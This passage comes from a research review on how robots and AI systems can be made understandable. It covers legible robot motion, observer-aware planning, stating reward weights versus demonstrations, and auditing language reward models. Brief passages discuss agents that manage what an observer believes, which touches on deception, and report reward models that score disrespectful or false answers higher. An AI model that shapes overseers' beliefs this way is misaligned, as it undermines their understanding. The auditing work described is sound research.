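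The two groups' agents drove about equally well from an ordinary start on the practice track. The agents that had received instructions did significantly better on new tracks, and also on the practice track when they started from an awkward position or when the researchers added noise to their actions. Their teachers gave significantly higher ratings than the other teachers for the practice track (p = 0.039), but not for new tracks (4.5 compared with 3.9, p = 0.34). People could choose any start, but only on the track they had taught on, so their tests gave them little idea of how the agent would drive on other tracks. Zhu, Oh and Simmons did not compare these tests with ones chosen by a program, and they leave a system that suggests informative starts to future work.

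Qian and Unhelkar made this comparison in the study of 24 people described earlier and found no significant difference in what people learned. Participants' preferences were clearer, with 92% rating the examples they had designed themselves as important to their learning and three quarters wanting both kinds of example and control over the mix. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that people did well with their own examples because they had a better sense of what they didn't know than the program's model of them captured.

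*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search for behavior in a library of recordings instead of setting it up. Users fill in menus that describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. They can ask, for example, for clips in which a car moves from the top lane to the bottom one while staying behind another vehicle. The program translates the request into temporal logic, a formal language for stating that something happens always, eventually or until something else does, and then looks for matching clips. It uses menus because free text failed in pilot sessions, where people wrote requests as vague as "The Frog can jump longer".

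People with some knowledge of AI found faults in an agent more successfully with this tool than with a fixed summary. An earlier version of the paper, *ASQ-IT* (2023), also reports that they felt more in control and were more open to new hypotheses. But users can only ask about features that an expert has chosen to include in the menus. If a search finds nothing, they can't tell whether the agent avoids that behavior or the situation never came up in the recordings.

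The policy-update study suggests dividing the choice of examples between the person and a program. After correcting a robot, a person would probably ask to see the same situation again. People found this demonstration the most helpful for understanding their feedback, but it left most of the harmful updates undetected. A program with access to both policies can search for differences where the person has no reason to look. Solomon and colleagues recommend showing both boards, the familiar one so people can see what their correction did and the contrast board so they can see what else changed.

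## Legible motion: changing a movement instead of choosing an example

The methods described so far select which behavior to show and leave the behavior itself alone. A robot can also change how it moves while it works, so that people nearby see sooner what it is about to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties of movement that are easy to confuse:

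- **Legibility** is how quickly and confidently an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it from a movement still in progress.
- **Predictability** is how well a movement matches what an observer who knows the goal expects.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference between predictable and legible motion with handwriting. Our friends expect our usual scrawl in our diary, so the scrawl is predictable, but we write more carefully when someone else has to read it.

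### From a partial movement to a goal

The observer in their model does inverse planning, like the people who watched dots move through mazes. Let *C* be the cost that the observer expects the robot to minimize, and let V_G(q) be the lowest possible cost of getting from position *q* to goal *G*. If the robot's hand has moved from its start *S* to *Q*, then

P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(S→Q) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

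The fraction compares the best route to *G* that begins with the observed movement against the best route overall. The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal G\* over the movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G\* | movement up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, where f(t) = T − t

and *T* is the duration. The predictability score is exp(−C) for the whole movement, so the cheapest route is always the most predictable.

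For example, suppose two bottles stand 20 cm apart, and the robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of the point midway between them. The robot's goal is the bottle on the right. The cost is path length, as in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) and *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), measured here in units of 10 cm. A direct reach is 41.2 cm long, and a curved reach that first swings 15 cm to the right is 45.6 cm. The table gives the probability that the right-hand bottle is the goal at three moments.

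| Part of the movement completed | Weight | Direct reach | Curved reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| One half | 2 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Weighted average | | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Halfway through the curved reach, the hand is 20.6 cm from the right-hand bottle and 32.0 cm from the other. The difference is 1.14 units, which gives odds of exp(1.14), or about 3 to 1.

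The cost of the movement so far, C(S→Q), is the same for both bottles, so it cancels out. The model's observer therefore considers only where the hand is now, even if it took a strange route to get there.

To generate a legible movement, Dragan and Srinivasa start from the most predictable one and adjust it repeatedly to raise the score. The exaggeration results from this optimization, without being programmed in, and is greater when the two objects are closer together. With three objects in a row, the direct reach is the most legible one for the middle object, because any swing would suggest one of its neighbors.

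### Testing exaggerated reaches on people

In an experiment by Dragan and Srinivasa, 432 people recruited online watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Right answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored zero. The average score was 6.75 for legible movements and 5.73 for predictable ones (p = 0.019), compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

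Other participants knew the goal, imagined the movement and rated how well the video matched what they had imagined. They rated the predictable movement higher for the dot and the human, but not for HERB. The printed p-value for the human is 0.28, which may be a misprint for 0.028. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object unless it came from the right. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. A robot can't compute what people will find legible if it is wrong about the cost function they expect it to minimize.

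Legible movement also seems to help when people have to act on what they infer. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015) found that legible movement led to more fluent collaboration than predictable movement did.

### How far a robot can exaggerate

The model's observer never becomes suspicious, so the optimization can keep making a movement stranger. With the cost Dragan and Srinivasa used, which adds up squared speeds, a wider swing always raises the score. But real people may conclude that the robot is broken or doing something else. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa therefore added a limit on the cost, C ≤ β, which they call a trust region.

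They tested seven limits on 297 people, using the dot. Every movement with β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one. The average score was highest at β = 40 and didn't fall significantly after that, even at β = 320. But at the highest limits, most people stopped the video near the beginning, so their answers didn't show whether the middle of the movement was confusing.

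In a follow-up, 90 people saw the first half of a movement and then named the goal. Those who saw the movement with β = 40 were more confident than those who saw β = 320. (The printed p-value is 0.45, but the *t* statistic of 2.43 corresponds to about 0.02.) Those who saw β = 320 were also much more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither object (p < 0.001). So there is good evidence that moderate exaggeration helps but extreme exaggeration confuses people. The value of 40 applies only to this scene and this cost function, and a designer would have to find the limit again for a real arm.

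### Goals now, trade-offs later

Dragan's 2017 overview uses the same formula for legible motion and the driving study. In both, the robot picks the behavior that gives an observer the strongest belief in the true value of a hidden quantity. But the two methods differ a good deal in practice.

Someone watching a legible reach knows the robot's trade-offs and infers its goal. In the driving study, people could see where the car was going and had to infer how it traded safety against delay. Knowing the goal of a reach is useful for only a few seconds, and the robot has to signal again on the next one, while someone who has learned a car's trade-offs can use that knowledge at every merge.

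A robot using legible motion conveys its goal by changing how it moves within a given scene. A teacher who selects examples instead changes the scene, and the robot moves optimally in it. Legible motion therefore makes the robot somewhat less efficient during the task. The curved reach above is 4.4 cm longer than the direct one, so a hundred such reaches add 4.4 meters. Selected examples don't slow the robot down later, but they take up people's time before the work starts, and people can't rearrange a real kitchen to make the robot's next action informative.

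The methods could also support each other. Legible motion works only if people know what the robot is minimizing, and five people's guesses about HERB suggest that they often don't. A short lesson with selected examples could teach them.

### When an observer takes the exaggeration at face value

An exaggerated movement isn't optimal for the task, so someone who assumes it is can infer the wrong weights. Suppose the delivery robot is heading for room X and there is a patch of mud in its way. Entering the mud is as bad as three steps, while the route around it takes two extra steps and at first leads toward room Y. To make its goal clear, the robot drives through the mud and gets one point less reward than it would have by going around.

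An observer who uses IRL concludes that mud is at most twice as bad as a step. If an earlier lesson showed the robot taking a two-step detour, which implies that mud is at least twice as bad, the only ratio left is exactly two. The observer has then ruled out the true ratio of three and can no longer predict what the robot will do at the next two-step detour.

The error can also affect safety. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the optimized movement passes much closer to an obstacle than people would expect, in order to distinguish the two goals. Someone who took this as the robot's normal behavior would think it gives less weight to avoiding collisions than it does. They asked people in their experiments about goals, not trade-offs, so it is unknown how often people make this mistake. But the person who thought HERB would reach around the other object to avoid knocking it over did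 explain a curve by a trade-off.

An unusual route doesn't always mislead an observer about the reward, as the people who moved back and forth over safe tiles showed. Dragan gives the example of a teacher who visits two equally valuable places to reveal the reward, although an expert would go only to the nearer one. A legible robot deviates to reveal its goal instead, and a movement that is good for one purpose can be bad for the other.

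An observer who knew that the robot was trying to make its objective clear could account for this by treating legibility as another feature in the reward. However, legibility depends on the observer's beliefs as well as on the robot's state and action. Most IRL methods use a weighted sum of features that depend only on state and action, so they cannot represent it.

### Planning with the observer's beliefs in the reward

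*A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021) extends the Markov decision process to include such a feature. The observer-aware version adds a list of "types" the agent might be, such as agents with different goals, and a rule for how the observer's belief about the type changes with each action. The agent's reward can then depend on that belief. To produce legible behavior, the reward can be the negative distance between the observer's belief and certainty about the true goal. If the observer gives the true goal a probability of 0.7 and the only other goal 0.3, the reward is −0.42.

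In one example, an agent stacks lettered blocks, and the observer knows it will spell either ARMS or RAMS. The most efficient first move toward ARMS is to unstack the S, but that is also a good first move toward RAMS. The legible agent starts by putting R on A, which makes RAMS harder to spell than ARMS.

The framework also offers an alternative to the trust region. The designer adds a type that acts at random, which lets the observer suspect that the agent is pursuing no goal, a possibility the original formula left out. The designer then penalizes the agent when the observer's belief in this type rises. In a maze where the agent had made a detour to rule out the wrong goal, this penalty made the detour smaller.

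Finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete even with a Bayesian observer, so it is at least as hard as the set cover problem behind minimal teaching sets. Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024), in *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, make the problem more manageable by dividing the observer's possible beliefs into a grid. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, allow for an observer who can't always see the agent, so the agent may choose a route partly because the observer can see it.

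Lepers and colleagues also note that an observer-aware agent's behavior will probably not exactly match any of the types on the observer's list. This is the general form of the mud problem, because the listed agents only pursue goals, while the real agent also manages what the observer thinks. Miura and Zilberstein raise a related problem in their discussion of deception, which is that a model of an unsuspecting observer no longer applies if the observer knows the agent is trying to influence them.

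*Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* adds that the robot has to evaluate its plan using the observer's model of the robot, which may differ from the robot's own. If a person thinks the robot can't open doors, seeing it drive toward a closed door won't suggest to them that it is going to the room behind the door. The paper also found that plans can be made much more legible in some tasks than in others.

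### Getting people used to the movement

People can also learn to predict a robot's unmodified movements. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa showed 25 people videos of the robot HERB reaching for a bottle in 13 places on a table. Before and after watching, participants looked at six test situations and picked the movement they expected from three options. Accuracy rose from 62% to 77%. It was highest, at 84%, in situations that were among the examples, and it didn't improve for bottle positions participants hadn't seen.

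The researchers then changed the weights in HERB's cost function to penalize moving the wrist more and the shoulder less. People now had to work out unfamiliar weights from optimal behavior, which is close to the problem that selected examples are meant to solve. Another 24 people improved only from 34% to 48%. In tests that offered both the robot's real movement and the more natural one, slightly more people still chose the natural one (48% compared with 43%). Showing 21 or 29 examples instead of 13 didn't help.

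The examples came from an evenly spaced grid, so the study doesn't show that well-chosen examples would also have failed. No group took the test twice without seeing examples, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Even so, people still guessed wrong about half the time after 29 demonstrations of a narrow task, which suggests that weights on an arm's joints are much harder to infer than a preference for avoiding mud. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) points out that the procedure varied the situation but never showed people a contrasting way of moving.

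Familiarity also led people to stand closer to the robot. Sixteen people stood beside the real robot, as close as they thought was safe. After watching the videos, they stood about 7 inches closer on average, and half were now too close. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable movement may sometimes be safer, because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much.

### Legible movement around people who are moving too

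In most early studies, people only watched the robot. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), a person and a robot control a movement together. The robot can't plan a whole legible path because it doesn't know what the person will do next, so it scores each action by how much more likely the action is under its best guess of the person's goal than under the goal most easily confused with that guess. If an action has a probability of 0.6 under the first goal and 0.2 under the second, the ratio is 3. People can then see from the movement which goal the robot has inferred, while they can still correct it.

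Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a hallway 2 meters wide while a robot came toward them. The researchers compared five controllers for the robot. One signaled which end of the hallway the robot was going to, three signaled which side it would pass on, and one signaled nothing. They measured how long before their closest approach the person and the robot were on course to pass at least 0.8 meters apart.

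| What the robot signaled | Time in advance (seconds) | Rated competence (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing the side that was emerging | 1.63 | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted to the walker | 1.16 | 5.66 |
| Passing side, fixed at random | 1.22 | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 4.62 |

Signaling the destination was no better than signaling nothing. This isn't surprising, since a robot in a hallway can only be going to the other end, and the most legible route to it is also the most predictable. The result shows that a designer has to choose which fact to signal before deciding how to signal it.

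It is less clear whether people understood the passing side sooner. Participants' ratings of how quickly they could tell where the robot wanted to go didn't differ significantly between controllers. The time in the table depends on both parties' movements, so it also rises when the robot gets out of the way early. The robot did 23% of the avoiding with the best controller and 14% when it signaled nothing. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that, for the two adaptive controllers, they can't separate the effect of clear signals from that of considerate behavior.

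In a second study, another 45 people answered questions about a recording while they walked. They rated the controllers about the same, but the two adaptive controllers still settled the passing side earlier than the one without signals (2.35 and 1.78 seconds in advance, compared with 0.81). People also walked more smoothly with the better of the two adaptive controllers.

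## Showing examples versus stating the reward

A robot that can exaggerate a reach to signal its goal could also announce the goal, and a robot that knows its reward weights could list them. The delivery robot might display "mud −3, step −1, charging station 3.5". A person can read this in seconds and has nothing left to infer, whereas the robot's two trips, one around the mud and one through it, show only that mud is between two and four times as bad as a step.

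The argument for showing examples rests on three premises. People find it hard to predict a robot's behavior from numbers. Some features have no clear name, so a list of their weights would mean little. And if the robot's objective is a trained network, it may have no weights that people can interpret. Researchers have mainly tested the first premise.

### Knowing the weights but not the route

Someone who knows the weights still has to plan the robot's route. In the skateboard task from Lee and colleagues' studies, suppose each step carries a penalty of 1 on foot and 0.5 on the skateboard. If the destination is 10 steps away, and the robot could walk 3 steps to the skateboard and then ride 11, fetching it is worthwhile because the total penalty is 8.5 instead of 10. If the destination is 6 steps away, and the robot would walk 3 steps to the skateboard and then ride 7, the total is 6.5, so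 walking directly is better. The weights are the same on both maps, but a person has to think of both routes and add up the penalties each time.

In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan tested how well people judge a plan when they know exactly what it should optimize. A robot had to deliver a package while limiting travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas. Participants received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's plan was the best available at those prices. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with different prices. Everyone saw the plan on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness, and could use a calculator.

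Half of the participants also saw between one and three alternative plans. To find them, the program takes each objective in turn and looks for the best plan that does better on that objective. A short text explains what the alternative would gain, what it would lose, and that the robot considers the gain not worth the loss. For example, the delivery robot could explain that driving through the mud would save two steps, but this isn't worth entering a patch of mud. That explanation gives the inequality m ≥ 2s directly, while someone watching the detour would have to work it out by imagining the other route.

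The 99 participants with valid answers judged three plans each. The odds of a correct judgment were 3.8 times as high with the alternatives as without them. According to the fitted model, a typical participant would correctly judge 68% of the suitable plans and 44% of the unsuitable ones without the alternatives, compared with 89% and 75% with them. So without the alternatives, people who knew the right weights did slightly worse than guessing when a plan conflicted with those weights, and they were no less confident about these answers.

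However, the alternatives also made the task easier, because participants could calculate a total for each plan and compare the totals. The study therefore shows that people have trouble thinking of alternatives, not that they can't use numbers. It also didn't compare this kind of explanation with teaching through examples.

### Stated weights against demonstrations

Lee's doctoral thesis makes that comparison, and *Improving the Transparency of Robot Policies Using Demonstrations and Reward Communication* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) revisits the subject. The thesis compares three groups of 68 people on the delivery and skateboard tasks. One group saw only the reward weights, as a bar graph with numbers. Another had the closed-loop lesson described earlier, with demonstrations, tests and corrections, and the third had both. The weights stayed on the screen during the final tests, so participants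 didn't have to remember them. As before, regret is the reward lost by following a participant's predicted route.

| What people received | Regret, delivery | Regret, skateboard | Rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weights only | 0.25 | 1.07 | 4.21 |
| Closed-loop lesson only | 0.16 | 0.33 | 3.65 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.32 | 4.19 |

Averaged over the two tasks, regret was 0.66 with stated weights, significantly higher than with the lesson (0.24) or with both (0.22). In the delivery task alone, the difference in regret between the weights and the lesson wasn't significant (p = 0.08).

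The people with stated weights were given the robot's exact reward, which demonstrations are supposed to teach, so their mistakes must have come from misreading the numbers or planning badly. Once people had taken the lesson, adding the exact weights barely improved their predictions. The lesson may therefore have helped mostly by showing how the reward turns into routes, and less by conveying the reward itself.

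Another result fits this interpretation. After the earlier comparison of closed-loop lessons, Lee asked participants to guess the weights. Only 52% to 59% of each group got the signs right, so many people who had just predicted the robot's routes were wrong about whether something was good or bad for it. Lee takes this as evidence that people probably don't infer rewards the way an IRL algorithm does.

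The comparison put stated weights at a disadvantage, because the group that saw only weights had no practice before the final tests, while the other groups had practice questions with feedback. A fourth group with weights and practice but no demonstrations would have shown how much of the benefit came from the examples. In the earlier study, people who watched demonstrations without any tests had a regret of 0.21 in the delivery task and 0.62 in the skateboard task. This suggests demonstrations alone also beat stated weights on the harder task, but Lee didn't assign people to these two groups at random. The closed-loop group's averages are identical in the two studies, so Lee probably used the same 68 people in both.

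The numbers were also awkward. Lee had scaled each weight to lie between 0 and 1, and one participant mentioned an energy change of 0.825%. A sentence such as "one patch of mud is as bad as three steps" might have worked better.

People who saw only the weights rated their understanding as highly as those who had both, and rated their instruction the easiest to use (3.76 out of 5, compared with about 3.2 for the other groups). They gave these ratings before the final tests, which might have changed their minds. Lee warns that people who feel they understand may stop learning too early.

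### Why another study favored stating the reward

Sanneman and Shah came to a different conclusion in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They compared many kinds of explanation for reward functions with different numbers of features. People had to think harder and understood less when there were more features, but stating the reward directly was effective regardless of the number tested. Lee reports that stating the reward did better than HIGHLIGHTS clips on the tests and in people's ratings, in a waypoint task and a grid world.

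HIGHLIGHTS is a weak baseline here because it picks critical states, which can reveal little about how a robot trades one feature against another. The closed-loop lesson was much more thorough. The two teams also measured understanding differently. Lee tested only whether people could predict routes, while Sanneman and Shah also asked about the agent's preferences and which features mattered, questions people can answer from a list of weights.

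*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) proposes four measures of how well a person's idea of a reward matches the robot's. A factor analysis of experimental data found two components, one for agreement about features and weights and one for agreement about behavior. This is a reason to distinguish knowing a robot's reward from predicting what it will do. Stating the weights gives people the first directly, while prediction tests measure the second.

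The studies also differ in what made a task complex. Lee's two tasks had three features each, so the number of features can't explain why stated weights did so much worse in the skateboard task. That task had a larger map (24 squares compared with 10), and the skateboard's value depended on the rest of the route. Stated weights may work well when a task has extra features but badly when it requires long plans.

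Neither method easily conveys a reward with many features. In *Making Robot Policies Transparent to Humans Through Demonstrations*, Lee points out that this line of research had taught only rewards with three features, and that people struggle to reason about statistical relationships among more than three variables. One solution is to state an abstraction, such as "avoids wet ground", instead of separate weights for mud, puddles and wet leaves. Sanneman and Shah found that abstractions supported understanding better than every other method they tested except direct statements, and reduced the workload when there were many features.

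An abstraction loses detail, though. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) relates workload to an explanation's complexity, and understanding to how well someone can predict the original concept from its abstraction. For example, someone told that the robot avoids wet ground can't predict whether it will choose the mud or the puddle.

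### Stating the reasons for one decision

Instead of stating its whole reward function, a robot can use reward decomposition to show how much of each kind of reward it expects from an action:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

If the reward is a weighted sum, each part is a weight multiplied by the expected count of its feature. Suppose the delivery robot is four steps from its destination, with one patch of mud in the way and a detour that takes two extra steps. Ignoring the discount factor, a bar chart would show −4 for steps and −3 for mud if the robot goes straight, and −6 and 0 if it goes around. From the detour alone, an observer can infer only that mud is at least as bad as two steps, but the chart shows that it is exactly three times as bad as one step.

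Septon, Huber and colleagues combined such bars with policy summaries in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They ran one study with 127 people on a highway game and another with 159 people on Pacman. Participants saw states chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random from the agent's usual play. Half the groups saw still images with reward bars, and the others saw short videos without bars. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants judged which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.

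The bars helped in both games. Assuming groups of equal size, the test statistics imply that a person with bars would outscore a person without them at least three times in four in Pacman (p < 0.001) and about two times in three in the highway game (p between 0.014 and 0.018). HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and only without the bars.

The researchers suggest that combining examples with a stated reward helps when an agent's priorities are close. The table gives the share of correct answers for two such agents. One was a car that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, and the other was a Pacman agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to normal pills.

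| What people saw | Fast car | Ghost-eating Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Random states | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Random states with bars | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS with bars | 0.55 | 0.31 |

This is weak evidence for the combination. Guessing among the three answers would score 0.33, so no group did better than chance on the Pacman agent. For the car, the confidence intervals of the two groups with bars overlap considerably.

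Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task also suited the bars very well. Participants ranked the same categories that the bars displayed and didn't have to predict any behavior. In Pacman, the researchers also used the agents' Q-values to help decide which answers were correct. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, describes a less favorable test, in which 124 people had to describe an agent's strategy in a strategy game. Participants did significantly better than the control group only when they had both reward bars and saliency maps.

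Reward bars can also mislead someone who reads them as weights. One of the Pacman agents earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost. It still concentrated on normal pills, because the maze contains so many of them. A tall bar for normal pills might wrongly suggest that the agent values one pill more than one ghost.

### Features without names and networks without weights

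Features that are hard to name make a reward harder to state, but designers can often work around this. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so Sukkerd and colleagues thought a total score would mean nothing to people. In their explanations, they instead reported the number of places where the robot would be "somewhat intrusive" or "very intrusive". Someone has to define these categories, but people can then understand them without a demonstration.

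Examples don't remove the need to name the features either. Everyone in Lee's comparison read a description of the features before the lesson, so even the group that wasn't told the weights had part of the reward function in words. This may be necessary, because no number of demonstrations could make up for a feature that Haug and colleagues' simulated learners didn't perceive. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot arm that, while still learning, names the feature that earlier demonstrations left unclear, so that the person knows what to demonstrate next.

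The claim about unreadable networks is plausible, but none of these comparisons tested it, because they all used rewards with separate, known parts. Reward decomposition works with a neural network only if the designer splits up the reward before training. A robot with an unreadable reward can still show people what it does, but SCOT and similar methods couldn't choose its examples, because they need features and weights too. Selecting critical states would work, because it needs only Q-values.

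A robot may still be able to describe the reward it has learned. In REVEALE, a system developed by Mahmud and colleagues, a person checks what a robot has learned by asking it questions. The robot answers by explaining how much different features contribute to its reward, and the person decides whether this matches what they intended.

### Choosing between them

An engineer checking whether a robot has the right weights should read the weights, if they exist. Demonstrations would convey them slowly, and many people in Lee's study couldn't even recover the weights' signs. Stating the weights may also be enough for a passenger or owner when there are few features and the routes are short. In the delivery task, people who were only told the weights did almost as well as those who only watched demonstrations (0.25 and 0.21).

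Examples are more useful when predicting the robot means comparing long routes, or when one choice changes the value of later ones. In these cases, the robot should usually state its reward as well. Adding the reward weights to a lesson of examples hardly improved predictions, but people who received both were more attentive than those who received only the lesson, and felt that each step taught them more. One person who had seen only the weights asked for a sample puzzle with the best moves, and one who had taken only the lesson wanted to know what the colored squares did. The combination can also be redundant, as it was for a participant who already knew to avoid a yellow square when the demonstration showed it.

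Examples and stated rewards could be combined more closely, as in Sukkerd and colleagues' explanations, where the robot shows its route next to the best alternative and states what it gained and gave up. Whichever format designers choose, they should then ask people a few questions about what the robot will do, because people who had read the reward weights felt sure they understood the robot but made the worst predictions.

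## Choosing examples to audit language reward models and AI agents

The rewards in those comparisons had a few named parts, so a robot could list them. Developers train language models with a different kind of reward. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer they prefer, and train a neural network, called a reward model, to give the preferred answers higher scores. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

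SCOT can't choose examples of such a reward because the inputs are texts, and nobody can list every text as they could the squares of a grid. Nobody knows in advance which features the network responds to, either, and its score comes from millions or billions of parameters instead of a few weights. But an auditor can submit any answer to a reward model and see the score, which a passenger can't do with a car's objective. An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks with software tools, is harder to audit because an auditor sees only its actions and what it writes.

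A reward model's scores have meaning only in comparison. If the answers y₁ and y₂ to a prompt *x* score r(x, y₁) and r(x, y₂), the standard formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is

P(y₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

When a reward model scores one answer 2 points above another, the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer is 88%, whether the scores are 3 and 1 or −7 and −9. A single score therefore gives an auditor very little information, so the natural example to show a person is a pair of answers.

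### Editing an answer until the preference flips

A pair of answers shows which one the reward model prefers but not why, because the two usually differ in many ways. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, look for the reason by editing the answers. In one of their examples, a student asks for advice about a school exam. When an edit makes the preferred answer vaguer, its score falls but stays above that of the rejected answer. When an edit makes it encourage cheating, its score falls below the rejected answer's. The first edit is a semifactual (the preference stays the same) and the second is a counterfactual (the preference flips). Like the delivery robot's two maps, the edits show that vagueness lowers the score by less than the original lead and encouraging cheating lowers it by more.

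The method uses 15 attributes that the researchers wrote down beforehand, such as correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. For each attribute, it has three steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, picks out the words in the two answers that are relevant to the attribute.
2. It rewrites the text around those words, making the preferred answer worse or the rejected answer better.
3. The reward model scores the new answer, and the program records whether the preference flips.

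This gives 30 edited answers for each pair. Jiang and colleagues tested the method on three small reward models and compared it with random rewrites by GPT-4o and with an older program, Polyjuice. The table shows the share of pairs for which each method could flip the preference both by worsening the preferred answer and by improving the rejected one.

| Source of the answers | Edits by attribute | Random rewrites | Polyjuice |
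|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness data | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Helpfulness data | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| HelpSteer2 (much longer answers) | 0.33 | 0.04 | not reported |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the method, because only the edits by attribute were made with instructions to change each answer in the direction that would flip the preference. Those edits also stayed closer in meaning to the originals, which matters more for an explanation, because a reader can't tell which change affected the score if an edit changes half the text.

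To choose a few pairs for a person to read, the program ranks the 15 attributes by how often editing them flips the preference across the whole dataset. For each pair, it then ranks the attributes by how much editing them changes the score. It selects the pairs whose rankings are most like the overall one, measured by Kendall's τ. This is the number of attribute pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of attribute pairs. Fifteen attributes form 105 attribute pairs, so if 84 are in the same order and 21 are reversed, τ is 0.6.

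One pair selected this way was about betting on dog fights. The reward model correctly preferred an answer that avoided the question. But edits that made this answer disrespectful to the user or added false information raised its score. Edits that added details on how to spot a winning dog raised the rejected answer's score, in one case above that of the evasive answer. Two reward models about 20 times larger, with 8 billion parameters each, also preferred some of the disrespectful versions.

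Jiang and colleagues used another pair of answers to compare two reward models with the same design but different training data. Both models preferred the answer that declined to give out information about the owner of a phone number. For the first model, each of the five most influential edits flipped the preference, including edits to how assertive or appropriate the answer was. For the second, only two of the top five did, and both concerned sensitive information. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model's preference has a more trustworthy basis. An auditor who saw only the original pair would have learned little about this difference, because both models preferred the same answer.

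The selection rule favors typical pairs, so it tends to miss rare but serious faults. The label on an edit records only what GPT-4o was told to change, and GPT-4o may have changed other things too. For instance, making a refusal more informative could easily make it less private. The researchers chose the 15 attributes themselves, so the method also has the problem of feature mismatch.

All the numerical tests were automatic, and no one had to predict the reward model's next preference. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) includes a test of people's predictions, but for language models that predict the next word. Ordinary methods for explaining why a model continued a sentence with "barking" tend to highlight the word immediately before it. A contrastive explanation highlights the words that made the model choose "barking" over a particular alternative. These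 explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict which of two words the model would choose. Contrasting edits may also help people predict a reward model's preferences, but choosing between two words is a much smaller task than choosing between two long answers.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Unlike contrastive edits, the method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) doesn't start from existing answers. The researchers used ten open reward models to score every possible single-token reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word or an emoji. The models had vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, few enough to score every one. The larger vocabulary would allow 65 billion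 two-token replies, and for longer replies the researchers used an optimization method that searches for extreme scores without trying every combination.

One of the smaller models gave its highest scores, about 4 to 4.6, to replies such as "love", "wonder", "hope" and "sonder". Its lowest scores, below −9, went mostly to slurs and words for violent crimes, but also to "pathologist" and "blacks", which both scored −9.25. Across the models, Christian and colleagues found low scores for references to several identity groups. They suggest that harmlessness training may be responsible. A model could learn to give such words low scores if they mostly appear in hateful text in the training data.

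The search produced several other findings:

- Reward models with similar training ranked the tokens quite differently, even when they came from the same developer.
- Scores separated good replies from each other more finely than bad ones.
- Asking about the worst thing instead of the greatest changed which words the scores separated most finely, much as a change of wording affects people's judgments.
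- Common tokens got higher scores than they deserved.

A designer can't assume, then, that one reward model with a high benchmark score will do the same job as another.

Showing people only the extremes can be repetitive, like a HIGHLIGHTS summary that consists of five narrow escapes. The twenty or so best replies from that smaller model contain only about nine different words, because "love", "Love" and "LOVE" are separate tokens. Such duplicates would be easy to remove, but it is harder to fix the fact that extremes show which replies a reward model scores highest and lowest but little about how it weighs one quality against another. Like critical states, extremes may be most useful for finding the relevant features. Without the list of extremes, an auditor probably would not have thought to check the score of "pathologist", even with a list of 15 attributes to work from. The auditor could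 then use contrastive edits to measure how much such a word changes the score of a normal answer.

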